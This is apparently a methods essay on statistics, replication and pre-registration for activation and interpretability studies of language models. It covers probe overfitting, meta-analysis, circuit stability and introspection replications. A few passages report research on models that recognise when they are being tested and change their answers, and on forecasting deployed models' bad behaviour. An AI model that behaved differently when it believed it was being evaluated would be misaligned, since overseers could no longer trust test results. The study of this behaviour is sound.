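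The paper's main claim is that training moves the identity signal from the direction of activations to their length. The evidence is that direction gives p = 0.002 in the base model but p = 0.439 in the trained model, where a measure that includes length gives p = 0.042. That last result would not be significant after correcting for even two comparisons, and the paper covers five measures and four models. Finding a significant result in one model but not in another also doesn't show that the models differ. That would require a direct test of the change.

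Shuffling the condition labels, as in the permutation tests described earlier, checks whether chance could produce the separation. If the real labels coincide with length, they will still separate the data better than shuffled labels do, even if length alone explains the separation.

To make a random direction, the researcher draws a random number for each coordinate of the activation and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Projecting the prompts' activations onto several hundred such directions shows how much separation an arbitrary direction gives. For a stricter comparison, the researcher builds directions in the same way as the original but from unrelated pairs, such as prompts about cooking and prompts about sport. If these directions also separate tests from ordinary use, the original direction is not specific to tests.

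In a randomised-network control, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, repeats the full analysis and calculates the p-value given above. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to them. Another option in the paper is to rotate the activations at random, which takes less compute. This is useless for a direction that the researcher refits afterwards, because rotation leaves its d and AUROC unchanged. A trained network may also represent format much better than a random one, so a format confound can pass the randomised-network control.

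The researcher can add a third condition, with prompts that share the suspected confound with A but lack the property. In the invented study, A averages 7 and B averages 5.5. If eight prompts as long as those in A, but without the property, averaged 6.8, length would appear to account for 1.3 of the 1.5 points between A and B. The remaining gap of 0.2 would have a 95% interval of about −1.4 to 1.8 if the spread were similar. With so few prompts, the third condition could raise serious doubt about the original claim but could not establish whether the claim is true.

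### Separating groups and predicting single prompts

Heidari and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.7 in all six models when they compared an honesty benchmark with real user messages. They acknowledge that the two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that this matters little because they derived the direction from matched pairs. Matching reduces the effect of these differences on the direction, but a long or formal test prompt can still have a high or low projection onto it for reasons unrelated to testing. Calculating AUROC from length alone on the same prompts would show how much of a problem this is.

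They also checked whether the probe predicts which prompts make a model mention that it is being tested. They generated three answers to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). The rank correlation between probe score and rating stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model. This is compatible with the high AUROC, which measures how well the probe separates prompts from different conditions, because these 1,000 prompts all come from one condition.

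A correlation of 0.19 is stronger than it looks here because almost all the ratings were 0. About 5% of Qwen3-32B's answers were rated above 0, so even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.39. If each answer counts as one observation, the observed correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for picking out those answers, or about 0.26 if the correlation is negative.

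The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence that the probe predicts little. The best random direction reached 0.134 in the same model, and in four of the six models random directions did better than the probe. This baseline is demanding because it compares the best of ten random directions per layer with a single probe direction.

The ratings are also uncertain because they depend on GPT-5.4's instructions. It rated 3–6% of answers from the trained Olmo models positive under the original instructions and 57–67% under looser ones. Most of the extra positive answers that the researchers read discussed the assigned role or task without mentioning a test. Under both sets of instructions, the ratings correlated with the probe no better than with random directions.

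The best evidence that the direction is related to testing comes from an intervention by Heidari and colleagues. They pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side of the direction while the model was writing, and the average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. Pushing equally hard along directions from unrelated pairs would test whether this effect is specific to evaluation.

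## Does the effect hold on new prompts, on new models and in other hands?

A reported Hedges' g or AUROC describes one set of prompts, one model and one team's analysis. Researchers have to vary each of these to learn whether the effect depends on it. In one case, an AUROC of 0.68 in cross-validation fell to 0.52 on new prompts.

### Five tests in order of severity

| Test | What changes | What a failure can reveal |
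|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Which of the original prompts train the probe and which test it | The probe fitted accidents of its training prompts |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | The prompts | The layer, wording or exclusions suited only the original prompts |
| A new kind of prompt | The source, format or writer | The score responds to a confound |
| Another model | The model | The effect belongs to one model or one way of training |
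| Another team | The people, the code and some of the choices | Coding errors, unreported choices or missing steps |

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the prompts into five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. Both prompts in a matched pair, and all prompts from the same template, have to stay in the same part, or the probe is tested on near-copies of its training prompts. This is a weak test of whether the effect holds on new prompts, because all the prompts share a source and the researcher has often seen results from all of them while choosing the analysis.

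New prompts are a fair test only if the researcher fixes the layer, token position, direction and exclusion rules before scoring the prompts. A researcher who dislikes the result and switches to another layer needs another set of prompts to test it, because the first set influenced the choice of layer.

An effect can pass a severe test and still fail a milder one, because the tests detect different faults. An effect that comes only from prompt length will pass cross-validation and recur on fresh prompts by the same writer. It will probably recur in other models too, and any team that reuses the prompts will confirm it.

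### A probe that failed on fresh prompts

Sadasivan tested whether a small model's activations show that it has answered a question correctly. He gave Gemma 4 E2B 100 prompts about French cooking and counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the facts on a checklist. He then trained a probe to predict correctness from the last layer's activation at the final token. Its AUROC was 0.683 in five-fold cross-validation.

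He then had another language model write 193 new prompts, trained the same kind of probe on the original 100, and tested it on the new ones. Two settings of the probe gave AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.516. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.79 for the cross-validated AUROC and 0.43 to 0.61 for the higher of the two new ones. The drop between them is 0.17, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.30. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its size is uncertain.

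The model answered 58% of the original prompts correctly but only 28.5% of the fresh ones, a difference far too large for chance. This suggests that the two sets came from different distributions, although Sadasivan describes them as coming from the same one. The test therefore also changed the kind of prompt. The probe may have learned which of the original topics the model knew well, which would help within the original set but be useless on other topics.

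The original result also depended on how the researcher defined a correct answer. When a language model rated the factual accuracy of answers to the same 100 prompts on a five-point scale, the cross-validated AUROC was only 0.533.

Sadasivan turned this experience into a five-step check:

1. Cross-validate on the original prompts, and do not treat a pass as evidence.
2. Test on fresh prompts from an independent source. He required an AUROC of at least 0.63, along with a second criterion based on how often the model asserts wrong answers.
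3. Fit probes for every related property, not only the one expected to work.
4. Average the activations of the last few layers, in case the chosen layer was a bad one.
5. Repeat the main test on a model from another family.

The second step mattered most. The third and fourth steps give a failed effect more chances to pass, so a single pass in either would need a correction for multiple comparisons. In the third step, three of five AUROCs on fresh prompts fell below 0.5, the lowest at 0.439. He reads this as a sign that the probe detects topic or length, but all three are within ordinary sampling error of 0.5.

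The later steps were also too imprecise to rule much out. Averaging four layers gave an AUROC of 0.557, with an interval of about 0.47 to 0.65 that includes his pass mark. The second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, answered only nine of the 193 fresh prompts correctly. Its AUROC was 0.519, with an interval of about 0.32 to 0.71, which is consistent with either no signal or a useful one.

Repeating an analysis can expose a false result even without new prompts. An early version of the same project showed a gain of 15.3 percentage points on a programming benchmark. The benchmark software had cut off answers at 512 tokens, and with a limit of 1,024 tokens the gain became a loss of 8 points. Sadasivan also tried five times to change a model's behaviour by damping selected attention heads. The one apparent success did not recur with a different random seed.

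### Perfect on the training questions

Vera reports both training and test results, so readers can see how much a probe has overfitted. For Mistral-7B answering grade-school mathematics questions directly, the AUROC was 1.00 on the training questions and 0.57 on the test questions (interval 0.37 to 0.79). The perfect training result means little, because the probe took tens of thousands of numbers per question as input and had only 120 training questions.

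The test result is also weak evidence that the signal is absent. Mistral answered 11% of the 200 questions correctly, so a test set of 40 would contain about four correct answers. For a set like that, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an AUROC interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.88. The published interval comes from a bootstrap, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few cases.

Vera tested 18 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting style. Training AUROC was at least 0.95 in all of them, while test AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86. Seventeen of the combinations had an interval, and six of those intervals lay entirely above 0.5. If the intervals are accurate, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so some of these probes probably detect something real.

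The main results table gives AUROCs for the nine combinations with step-by-step reasoning that differ from those on the 40 test questions. Its intervals are about half as wide, as one would expect from using all 200 questions instead of 40. Three of the nine intervals in the table exclude 0.5, but only one of those three combinations has an interval that excludes 0.5 on the test questions. For Llama on multiple-choice mathematics, the AUROC is 0.61 in the main table and 0.46 on the test questions. The two intervals overlap widely, so the results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the 0.61 would be too confident.

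### Does the same part of the model win again?

Many papers also claim that an effect sits in a particular layer, feature or group of components, but this location can change even when the effect recurs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much it changes for circuits, small sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. One of their tasks was to predict a year that comes after the one in the prompt.

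One study drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, searched for the circuit again with each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The Jaccard index is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 20 connections each share about 14.

New datasets from the same generator gave a higher average, 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections, but the averages are hard to compare because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. In addition, two new datasets should differ about as much as two resamples of the same size, so the new datasets may have been larger or more uniform.

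Changing the method had a much greater effect. In one model, two ways of searching for the year-comparison circuit found 10 and 28 connections, of which only three were shared (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits disagreed with the full model on about the same share of prompts, 20% and 19%, so reproducing the model's behaviour was not enough to show which circuit was right.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A study that picks the best of 32 layers can apply the same idea by resampling the prompts, repeating the whole search and counting how often each layer is chosen. If the chosen layer varies between layer 9 and layer 27, the data do not support a claim about layer 22, even if g is large throughout.

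### Can a model detect a concept placed in its activations?

Experiments on introspection show how a question can remain open after several replications. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic tested whether its Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. The researchers recorded a model's activation for "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activation for other words. They added the resulting concept vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named the concept before its own text could have revealed the concept.

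Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected thought in about 20% of trials with 50 random words, at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. If 20% means 10 of 50, the 95% interval is 11% to 33%. As a yes-or-no score, these reports have an AUROC of only 0.60, but a positive report is strong evidence of an injection because false alarms are rare.

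The 20% may be inflated by the winner's curse, because it is the best result from several layers and strengths. A second version of the prompt told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the rate was 18% over 50 trials. This suggests that the first figure was not greatly inflated. It also weakens the explanation that the model claims a detection only to get a chance to mention the word.

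### What 0 of 400 rules out

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public weights, and found no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The 400 trials covered two concepts (love and text in capital letters), five injection strengths and two framings of the question, with 20 trials of each combination. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, while strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of nonsense. Further searches over strengths and layers also found no successes.

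If the trials were independent, 0 successes in 400 trials would rule out a success rate above 0.9%. But an effect might appear at only one strength, and 0 successes in the 80 trials at each strength would rule out only rates above 4.5%. For a single combination of concept, strength and framing, 0 successes in 20 trials would rule out only rates above 17%.

These limits apply only to the two concepts tested. A claim about concepts in general needs concepts as the unit of analysis, and there were only two. Suppose Llama could always detect 20% of concepts and never detect the rest. There would be a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that two randomly chosen concepts would both fail, however many times the researcher repeated the trials. Testing fourteen randomly chosen concepts once each would have given a 96% chance of at least one success.

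The null result is somewhat more informative than it would be for two randomly chosen concepts, because both had worked in Anthropic's examples and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract concepts. If Llama had the same ability in the same form, failure on both would be surprising.

The result also doesn't show why the two models differ. The researcher ran Llama at reduced (8-bit) precision, because the full version was too expensive, and used different software to inject the vectors. Either change could have disturbed the effect. They tentatively attribute the ability to Anthropic's training methods, but the models also differ in their data and design, and perhaps in size. The experiment still counts against the claim that any sufficiently large, trained chat model will pass this test.

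### A bias towards "yes"

In some replications on smaller open models, injections made the models say "yes" even to questions unrelated to introspection. *Introspection or confusion?* describes tests on Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether it detected an injected thought. As a control, each model was also asked whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

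The experimenter measured the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word, which can shift even when the answer does not change. Stronger injections raised this difference for both the introspection question and the arithmetic question, and the two curves had nearly the same shape. At one intermediate strength, the model said "yes" to the introspection question and "no" to the arithmetic one, so counting answers at that strength alone would have made a general bias toward "yes" look like introspection.

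Anthropic had also tried unrelated yes-or-no questions and reported no increase in "yes" answers, but did not show the data. A bias towards "yes" explains its main result less completely, because the model had to name the concept, but the bias remains a serious problem for replications that count only "yes" answers.

A reader of *Introspection or confusion?* then ran the test on two Gemma 2 models, using concept vectors made with Anthropic's method. For some words, such as "sandwich", the introspection answer shifted towards "yes" at lower strengths than the control answer did, while for others, such as "water", both answers shifted together. The answers separated in more cases in the larger model, which has 27 billion parameters. These results are partly positive at best, because the reader posted examples without saying how many words fell into each group. A stronger test would fix a list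 of 50 words, compute the gap between the two questions for each word at one strength, and report the average gap with its interval.

### A related effect in fourteen models

Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* has replicated much more widely. The researchers asked models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. In every Claude model they tested, the activations resembled the word's concept vector more closely when the model was told to think about the word.

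Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship for replications of AI safety studies in the summer of 2026, supported a replication on 14 open models from three families, with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. The effect appeared in all 14, with no clear trend by size. In the Gemma models, a few enormous coordinates dominated the comparison and made the results very noisy until the team subtracted the average activation.

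To compare models, the team took the gap between the two instructions at each word's best layer and divided it by the standard deviation across sentences, which gives a measure similar to Cohen's d. Larger models have more layers and therefore more chances of a high maximum, so the team searched the same 19 relative depths in every model.

This replication supports the effect. But if a model with 0.3 billion parameters behaves in the same way, the effect is unlikely to require anything like awareness of one's own thoughts. The team suspects a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks certain words as worth attending to. Because the team reused the original words and sentences, the result extends the finding to new models but not to new material.

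Second Look Research also reports that the results of Google's earlier experiments on monitoring models' written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models first tested. It planned a pilot for the autumn of 2026 in which a student would rerun selected experiments whenever a new model came out, for up to about $5,000 per paper. The fellows often found that published code was incomplete or used different settings from the paper. The original study may also be in newer models' training data, so its prompts may not be new to them.

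AI agents may reduce the effort of reproducing studies. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 16 papers, and human experts and a language model graded the results.

### Emotions in a base model

Replicators learn more from a conflicting result if they change one thing at a time. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions along two main axes familiar from psychology, pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, keeping every setting the original paper disclosed and stating a rule for each step it did not specify.

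The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones about 171 emotions. The results were close:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance along the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

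The human ratings cover only 45 of the emotions, so the correlations are imprecise. The interval is about 0.54 to 0.84 for a correlation of 0.72 and 0.68 to 0.89 for one of 0.81. These intervals overlap substantially, so the lower value for valence is not evidence of disagreement.

Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, although the arousal figures are almost identical. He required each axis to be stable across sets of emotions and ranges of layers, and arousal met that standard only with all 171 emotions and in late layers. He set no numerical thresholds in advance, so another researcher could reasonably have counted arousal as replicated.

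Much of the pattern was present in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The correlation with valence was 0.48 in the embeddings, while the correlation with arousal rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 in the chosen layer. Part of the replicated pattern therefore reflects facts about words that any model trained on English might learn. Gemma differs from Claude in family, developer and training, so the agreement is impressive, but a failure to replicate would have been hard to explain. Claude also wrote the stories for both studies, so the studies do not show whether the pattern holds for text by other writers.

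### Judging whether two results agree

Judging a replication by whether it is statistically significant can mislead in small studies, though the practice is common. In the invented study with eight prompts per condition, g is 0.97 with p = 0.06. Suppose a second team uses 20 prompts per condition and finds a g of 0.15, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.77. Neither result is significant, but this does not show whether they agree.

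The direct comparison is the difference between the two effects, with an interval based on both standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard errors are 0.53 and 0.32, so the difference of 0.82 has an interval from −0.39 to 2.03. The studies could have the same true effect or very different ones. Comparing the two studies' intervals by eye is less reliable, because they can overlap even when the difference between the effects is significant.

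A prediction interval shows where the replication's result should fall if both studies have the same true effect. It is wider than the original confidence interval because it allows for sampling error in both studies. For the invented study and a replication with 20 prompts per condition, it runs from −0.26 to 2.20. Almost any plausible result would fall inside that range, including zero, so a result inside it is only weak evidence that the effect replicated. If both studies had 50 prompts per condition, the interval would be 0.38 to 1.56, and a replication g of 0.15 would clearly disagree with the original result.

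### Pooling several small studies

Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose that three teams write their own prompts and repeat the invented study on the same model:

| Study | Prompts per condition | g | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.97 | −0.07 to 2.01 | 10% |
| Replication 1 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.43 to 1.77 | 23% |
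| Replication 2 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.77 | 27% |
| Replication 3 | 30 | 0.45 | −0.06 to 0.96 | 40% |

Only one of the four is significant, so a count would suggest that the effect usually fails. The simplest meta-analysis assumes a single true effect and gives each study a weight w of 1/SE²:

pooled g = Σ(w × g) / Σw

SE of pooled g = 1/√Σw

The weights add up to 36.7 and the products w × g add up to 21.0, so the pooled g is 0.57. Its standard error is 0.165 and its interval runs from 0.25 to 0.89. If the assumption is right, the four studies together are good evidence of an effect.

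Replications 1 and 2 give some reason to doubt it. Their intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.95 has an interval from 0.04 to 1.86. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between studies, for example because the teams wrote different kinds of prompts. It first measures the scatter of the results:

Q = Σ w × (g − pooled g)²

With k studies and one true effect, Q should be around k − 1, which is 3 here. It is 4.96. The estimated variance of the true effects is

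τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

or zero if the result is negative. Here τ² is 1.96/25.9, or 0.076, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.28. Adding τ² to each squared standard error and recalculating the weights gives a pooled g of 0.60, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.03.

Even this interval is too narrow, because four studies give only a rough estimate of τ². The Hartung–Knapp method, which bases the standard error on the observed scatter and uses the t distribution, gives an interval from −0.10 to 1.30. A common formula for predicting the true effect in a fifth, similar study gives a range from −0.9 to 2.1. The best estimate is a moderate average effect, but four studies are too few to predict what effect another team would find with its own prompts.

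The calculation is worth repeating without the original study, because people usually replicate results that looked promising. Under the simplest method, the three replications alone give 0.53, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.87.

Averaging effect sizes across studies makes sense only if the studies use the same standardiser and unit of analysis and are independent of each other. Running the same 20 prompts on four models does not give four independent studies, because one odd prompt can affect all four results.

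### How much effects shrink in other sciences

No large replication project seems to exist for activation studies. The closest comparison is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. After weighting by paper, 49.3% of the replications were significant in the original direction. The median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, so low power is not the main reason the others failed.

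The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a drop in d from about 0.52 to 0.20, or in AUROC from 0.64 to 0.56. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, but the original papers reported hardly any others. In a subsample of 200, about 90% of the outcomes were significant.

The replication success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of 13 criteria defined success. The strictest required the original effect to lie inside the replication's confidence interval. The most lenient combined both studies in a meta-analysis, which counts the original evidence again. About half of the replications fell inside the prediction interval.

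These figures come from studies of people. Activation studies may do better because fixed texts give scores with almost no measurement error, or worse because researchers can quickly search thousands of layers and features. As a rough planning guide, someone replicating a g of 1 could check the study's power for a true effect of 0.4, which is 60% smaller. With 17 prompts per condition, a study has 80% power to detect an effect of 1 but only about 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4. Reaching 80% power for the smaller effect takes about 100 prompts per condition.

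## What does pre-registration fix, and how is it done for experiments on models?

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, choice of data and planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the results. Readers can then tell predictions from patterns the researchers noticed afterwards, and they know how many comparisons a p-value has to account for. Pre-registration doesn't make a measure valid or the code correct. If an experiment takes only minutes to run, the date is weak evidence that the researchers hadn't already seen the results.

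### Why the order matters

Suppose two researchers each report a difference at layer 14 of a 32-layer model, with the same g and the same p-value of 0.03. The first named layer 14 in advance, while the second scanned every layer and picked the best. If there were no real difference, the first would have had a 5% chance of a significant result and the second up to 81%. Because the published numbers are the same, readers can tell the two cases apart only from a dated plan. A plan also addresses Gelman and Loken's concern about researchers who run a single analysis but let its details depend on the data.

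The number of planned tests determines the correction for multiple comparisons. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared models' accuracy with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. The plan listed 15 tests (three models on five benchmarks) and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Nine tests passed. Three others had p-values between 0.017 and 0.034, so an author free to choose the threshold afterwards could have reported twelve passes.

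If a claim requires every test to pass, no correction for multiple testing is needed. *Before the Choice* (2026) used this rule for a probe meant to predict a model's upcoming choices, which had to beat all four baselines. The probe was right for both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% expected from guessing. It beat one baseline, which scored zero, and did far worse than another, which scored 19.5%. The paper concludes that the hypothesis was not met. Without the rule, it could have presented the one win as a positive result.

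### A plan for an activation study

Suppose the invented study with eight prompts per condition was a pilot, and the researcher now wants to test its result on new prompts. The plan could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this model, A prompts score higher than B prompts |
| Earlier work | 16 pilot prompts; 32 layers, two token positions and three wordings tried; layer 14 looked best |
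| Model | Exact checkpoint, numerical precision and software versions |
| Prompts | 64 new prompts per condition, each from its own template, stored word for word and not yet run |
| Exclusions | Duplicates and prompts over 60 tokens, before scoring; none afterwards |
| Length check | Token count alone must give an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6; otherwise, new prompts before scoring |
| Score | Layer 14, last token, projection onto the A-minus-B direction from the pilot prompts |
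| Unit of analysis | The prompt |
| Primary effect size | Hedges' g with the pooled standard deviation and a 95% noncentral t interval |
| Smallest effect of interest | g = 0.5 |
| Supported | The whole interval is above 0 |
| Failed | The whole interval is below 0.5 |
| Unclear | Anything else |
| Correction | None for the single primary test; permutation of the maximum for a secondary scan of all layers |
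| Control | The same analysis with 20 directions from unrelated prompt pairs; the effect counts as specific only if its g exceeds all 20 |
| Changes | A dated log that states what the researcher had seen at the time |

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest true effect that the researcher would not want to miss, and stating it in advance makes it possible to define which results would count against the prediction. If it is set at 0.5 and each condition has 64 prompts, a measured g above about 0.35 supports the claim, a g below about 0.15 counts as a failure, and values in between are unclear. The study then has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if the true effect is 0.5, and about an 80% chance of a clear failure if the true effect is zero. With 20 prompts per condition, the chance of a clear failure when the true effect is zero falls to about a third, and most such studies would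 end as "unclear".

The row on earlier work follows a template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper about experiments that treat models as participants. Under the template, researchers report exact model versions, verbatim prompts, and how many prompt drafts and models they tried. Trying fifteen drafts of a prompt is not misconduct, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have kept the draft that gave the expected result.

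It also helps to run the whole plan on simulated scores before registering it. This could have exposed a flaw in the plan for *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026). Fukushima studied groups of 32 language-model agents that debate a claim, and predicted that they would stop settling on the wrong answer once each agent read fewer than about 6.4 messages per round. The prediction came from a theory of long-run behavior, but the experiment lasted only eight rounds. Fukushima's simulation showed that this was too few to detect the predicted point with the registered criterion, even if the theory's inputs had been right.

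### What a date proves

Most of the 2026 studies recorded their plans in a public registry or in a commit, a saved version of a project's files in a system such as git. Some also recorded a hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters a single character of the file.

| Form | Who vouches for the date | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | An outside organisation | The researcher ran the experiment first |
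| Commit that was public at the time | The hosting service and anyone who made a copy | The researcher ran the experiment first |
| Commit published with the paper | The author | The author also wrote or changed the plan later |
| Hash in a private repository | The author | The same, and readers can't see the plan until the author releases it |

Kurtulush registered the study on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, on 9 May 2026. Kurtulush had already seen one model's accuracy on two of the five benchmarks, and said so in the registration. The prediction that written reasoning helps with mathematics was also safe, because a review of more than 100 papers had already found this. Kurtulush made a riskier prediction that written reasoning might reduce accuracy on general-knowledge and science questions, but in all six comparisons accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

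Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, registered four hypotheses on OSF before training the 45 small models that would test them. Registering at that point is stronger evidence of a real prediction, because the models did not exist yet and took 31 hours to train. Cacioli also disclosed the pilot study that had suggested the hypotheses.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) comes with its plan and code so that readers can check that each prediction preceded its data. This check is only as reliable as the repository's dates, and git lets authors set any commit date. Fukushima acknowledges a similar weakness, describing the timestamps and hashes as "local records, not a third-party registry". Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, kept the plans for three studies in a private repository and registered a fourth on OSF.

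Private records are weak evidence that a successful prediction was made in advance, but they are more convincing for a failed one, such as Fukushima's, because researchers have little reason to invent a prediction that turned out wrong. Authors who don't want to reveal their prompts early can publish a hash of the plan file in a registry on the day they finish the plan, and release the file later.

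Some researchers also use code to guard against looking at test data by accident. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that simulate fluids, the code opened certain test sets only if the plan was committed and unmodified, and each test set was meant to be used only once. A determined author could still bypass such a lock.

Plans can change legitimately before data collection. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, has six plans dated between 31 August and 15 September. The later plans draw on lessons from the models already tested. For one model, the researchers withdrew a pass criterion on the day they committed the plan, before taking any measurements. The dated record shows that the change could not have depended on that model's results.

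### Predictions that failed

Setting a threshold in advance can make it clear when a prediction has failed. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a theory that predicts when sparse autoencoders will show absorption, a problem in which one feature for a general concept, such as fruit, replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. Across 50 families of related words, they correlated a quantity from the theory with how often the words in a family shared the same strongest feature. A correlation ρ of −0.6 or below would pass, and one above −0.3 would falsify the prediction. The result was +0.41, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.62, so the prediction failed.

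They traced the positive correlation to family size. In a family of K words, any one feature has a 1/K chance of being the strongest, so small families look more absorbed than large ones. Subtracting this baseline brought the correlation close to zero, which no longer contradicts the theory but does not support it either.

Zhang and colleagues then developed a different measure on a set of discovery families, froze it and applied it to families they had not used. The correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families, with an interval of about −0.73 to −0.44 by the standard formula) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families), using a different version of the measure at each layer. This is good evidence that the new measure picks up something, because the test families played no part in choosing it. The abstract reports these two successes but omits the first measure's failure, which the paper describes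 in its methods, limitations and appendix.

Plans also limit what researchers can claim after correcting a mistake. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave badly in real use. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in some of the registered estimates. They also found that one rate for an earlier model should have been 267.7 incidents per 100,000 responses instead of 74. With the corrections, the first hypothesis was not supported. The second had p < 0.05, but the researchers no longer call it confirmatory because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. Xu and Chen were stricter and downgraded every result of their fourth study to descriptive because they had not committed certain hashes before the first replication run.

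Cacioli's third hypothesis, which only just failed, was that a small model would become steadily more likely to predict a noun the more often a text had used it to label an object. More than half of the test items had to show this pattern in each of nine groups of models. Eight groups passed, but in the ninth only 12 of 25 items showed the pattern, one short of a majority. Cacioli reports the hypothesis as partly confirmed. The other three hypotheses succeeded, but the fourth follows from the first, so "three out of four" overstates how many separate predictions came true.

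A plan should also state what the researchers will do if a check fails. Kurtulush set a target of at least 0.7 for an independent model's agreement with the study's classification of benchmark questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.293. Kurtulush reported this and kept the main analysis, arguing that it depends only on broader classes of difficulty. That may be right, but readers would have more reason to accept the argument if it had been in the plan.

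### Labelling what came afterwards

Pre-registration doesn't forbid unplanned analyses, but it does require authors to label them. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, lists the status and outcome of more than sixty analyses. The study asks whether a model computes intermediate values, such as a + b on the way to a + b − c, and whether a probe that seems to find them is only reading copies of the inputs. The main labels are:

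- pre-registered, with thresholds frozen in a commit before the run;
- exploratory, with a decision rule written in the code before the data but no frozen plan;
- post hoc, in some cases with a rule for reading the result that Merin wrote down before seeing it;
- pilot, run to design a later study.

The list makes weak points easy to find. Merin's first study of intermediate values found an effect of 0.118, below the required 0.15. The second study passed a threshold of only 0.025, which Merin set after seeing the first result. One important test failed on a case where the model was certain to compute the value, so Merin replaced it with a new test and fixed the design before trying it on fresh cases. One of these cases was unusable because the model's accuracy was 78% and the plan required 80%. Merin chose another model after seeing that result. Each of these decisions is reasonable, but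 together they gave Merin several chances to confirm the claim.

Unplanned findings can become predictions in a later test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a popular way of grading explanations of sparse autoencoder features, in which a language model reads an explanation and decides whether the marked words in a text fit it. Chen noticed that a rule that counts the marks and ignores the explanation had a balanced accuracy of 90.5% on GPT-2 features. Because this rule came from looking at the data, Chen then tested it unchanged on 500 other features. It scored 90.2%, against 84.4% for the language-model graders. The exploratory result was correct, but only the second test could show that Chen had not picked a rule that happened to fit the first set of features.

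### Does pre-registration change results?

The best-known evidence comes from registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan before data collection and commits to publishing the article whatever the result. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap could come from the choice of topics, since many of the registered reports were replications of doubtful findings. But even among the registered reports that tested new ideas, the share was only 50%.

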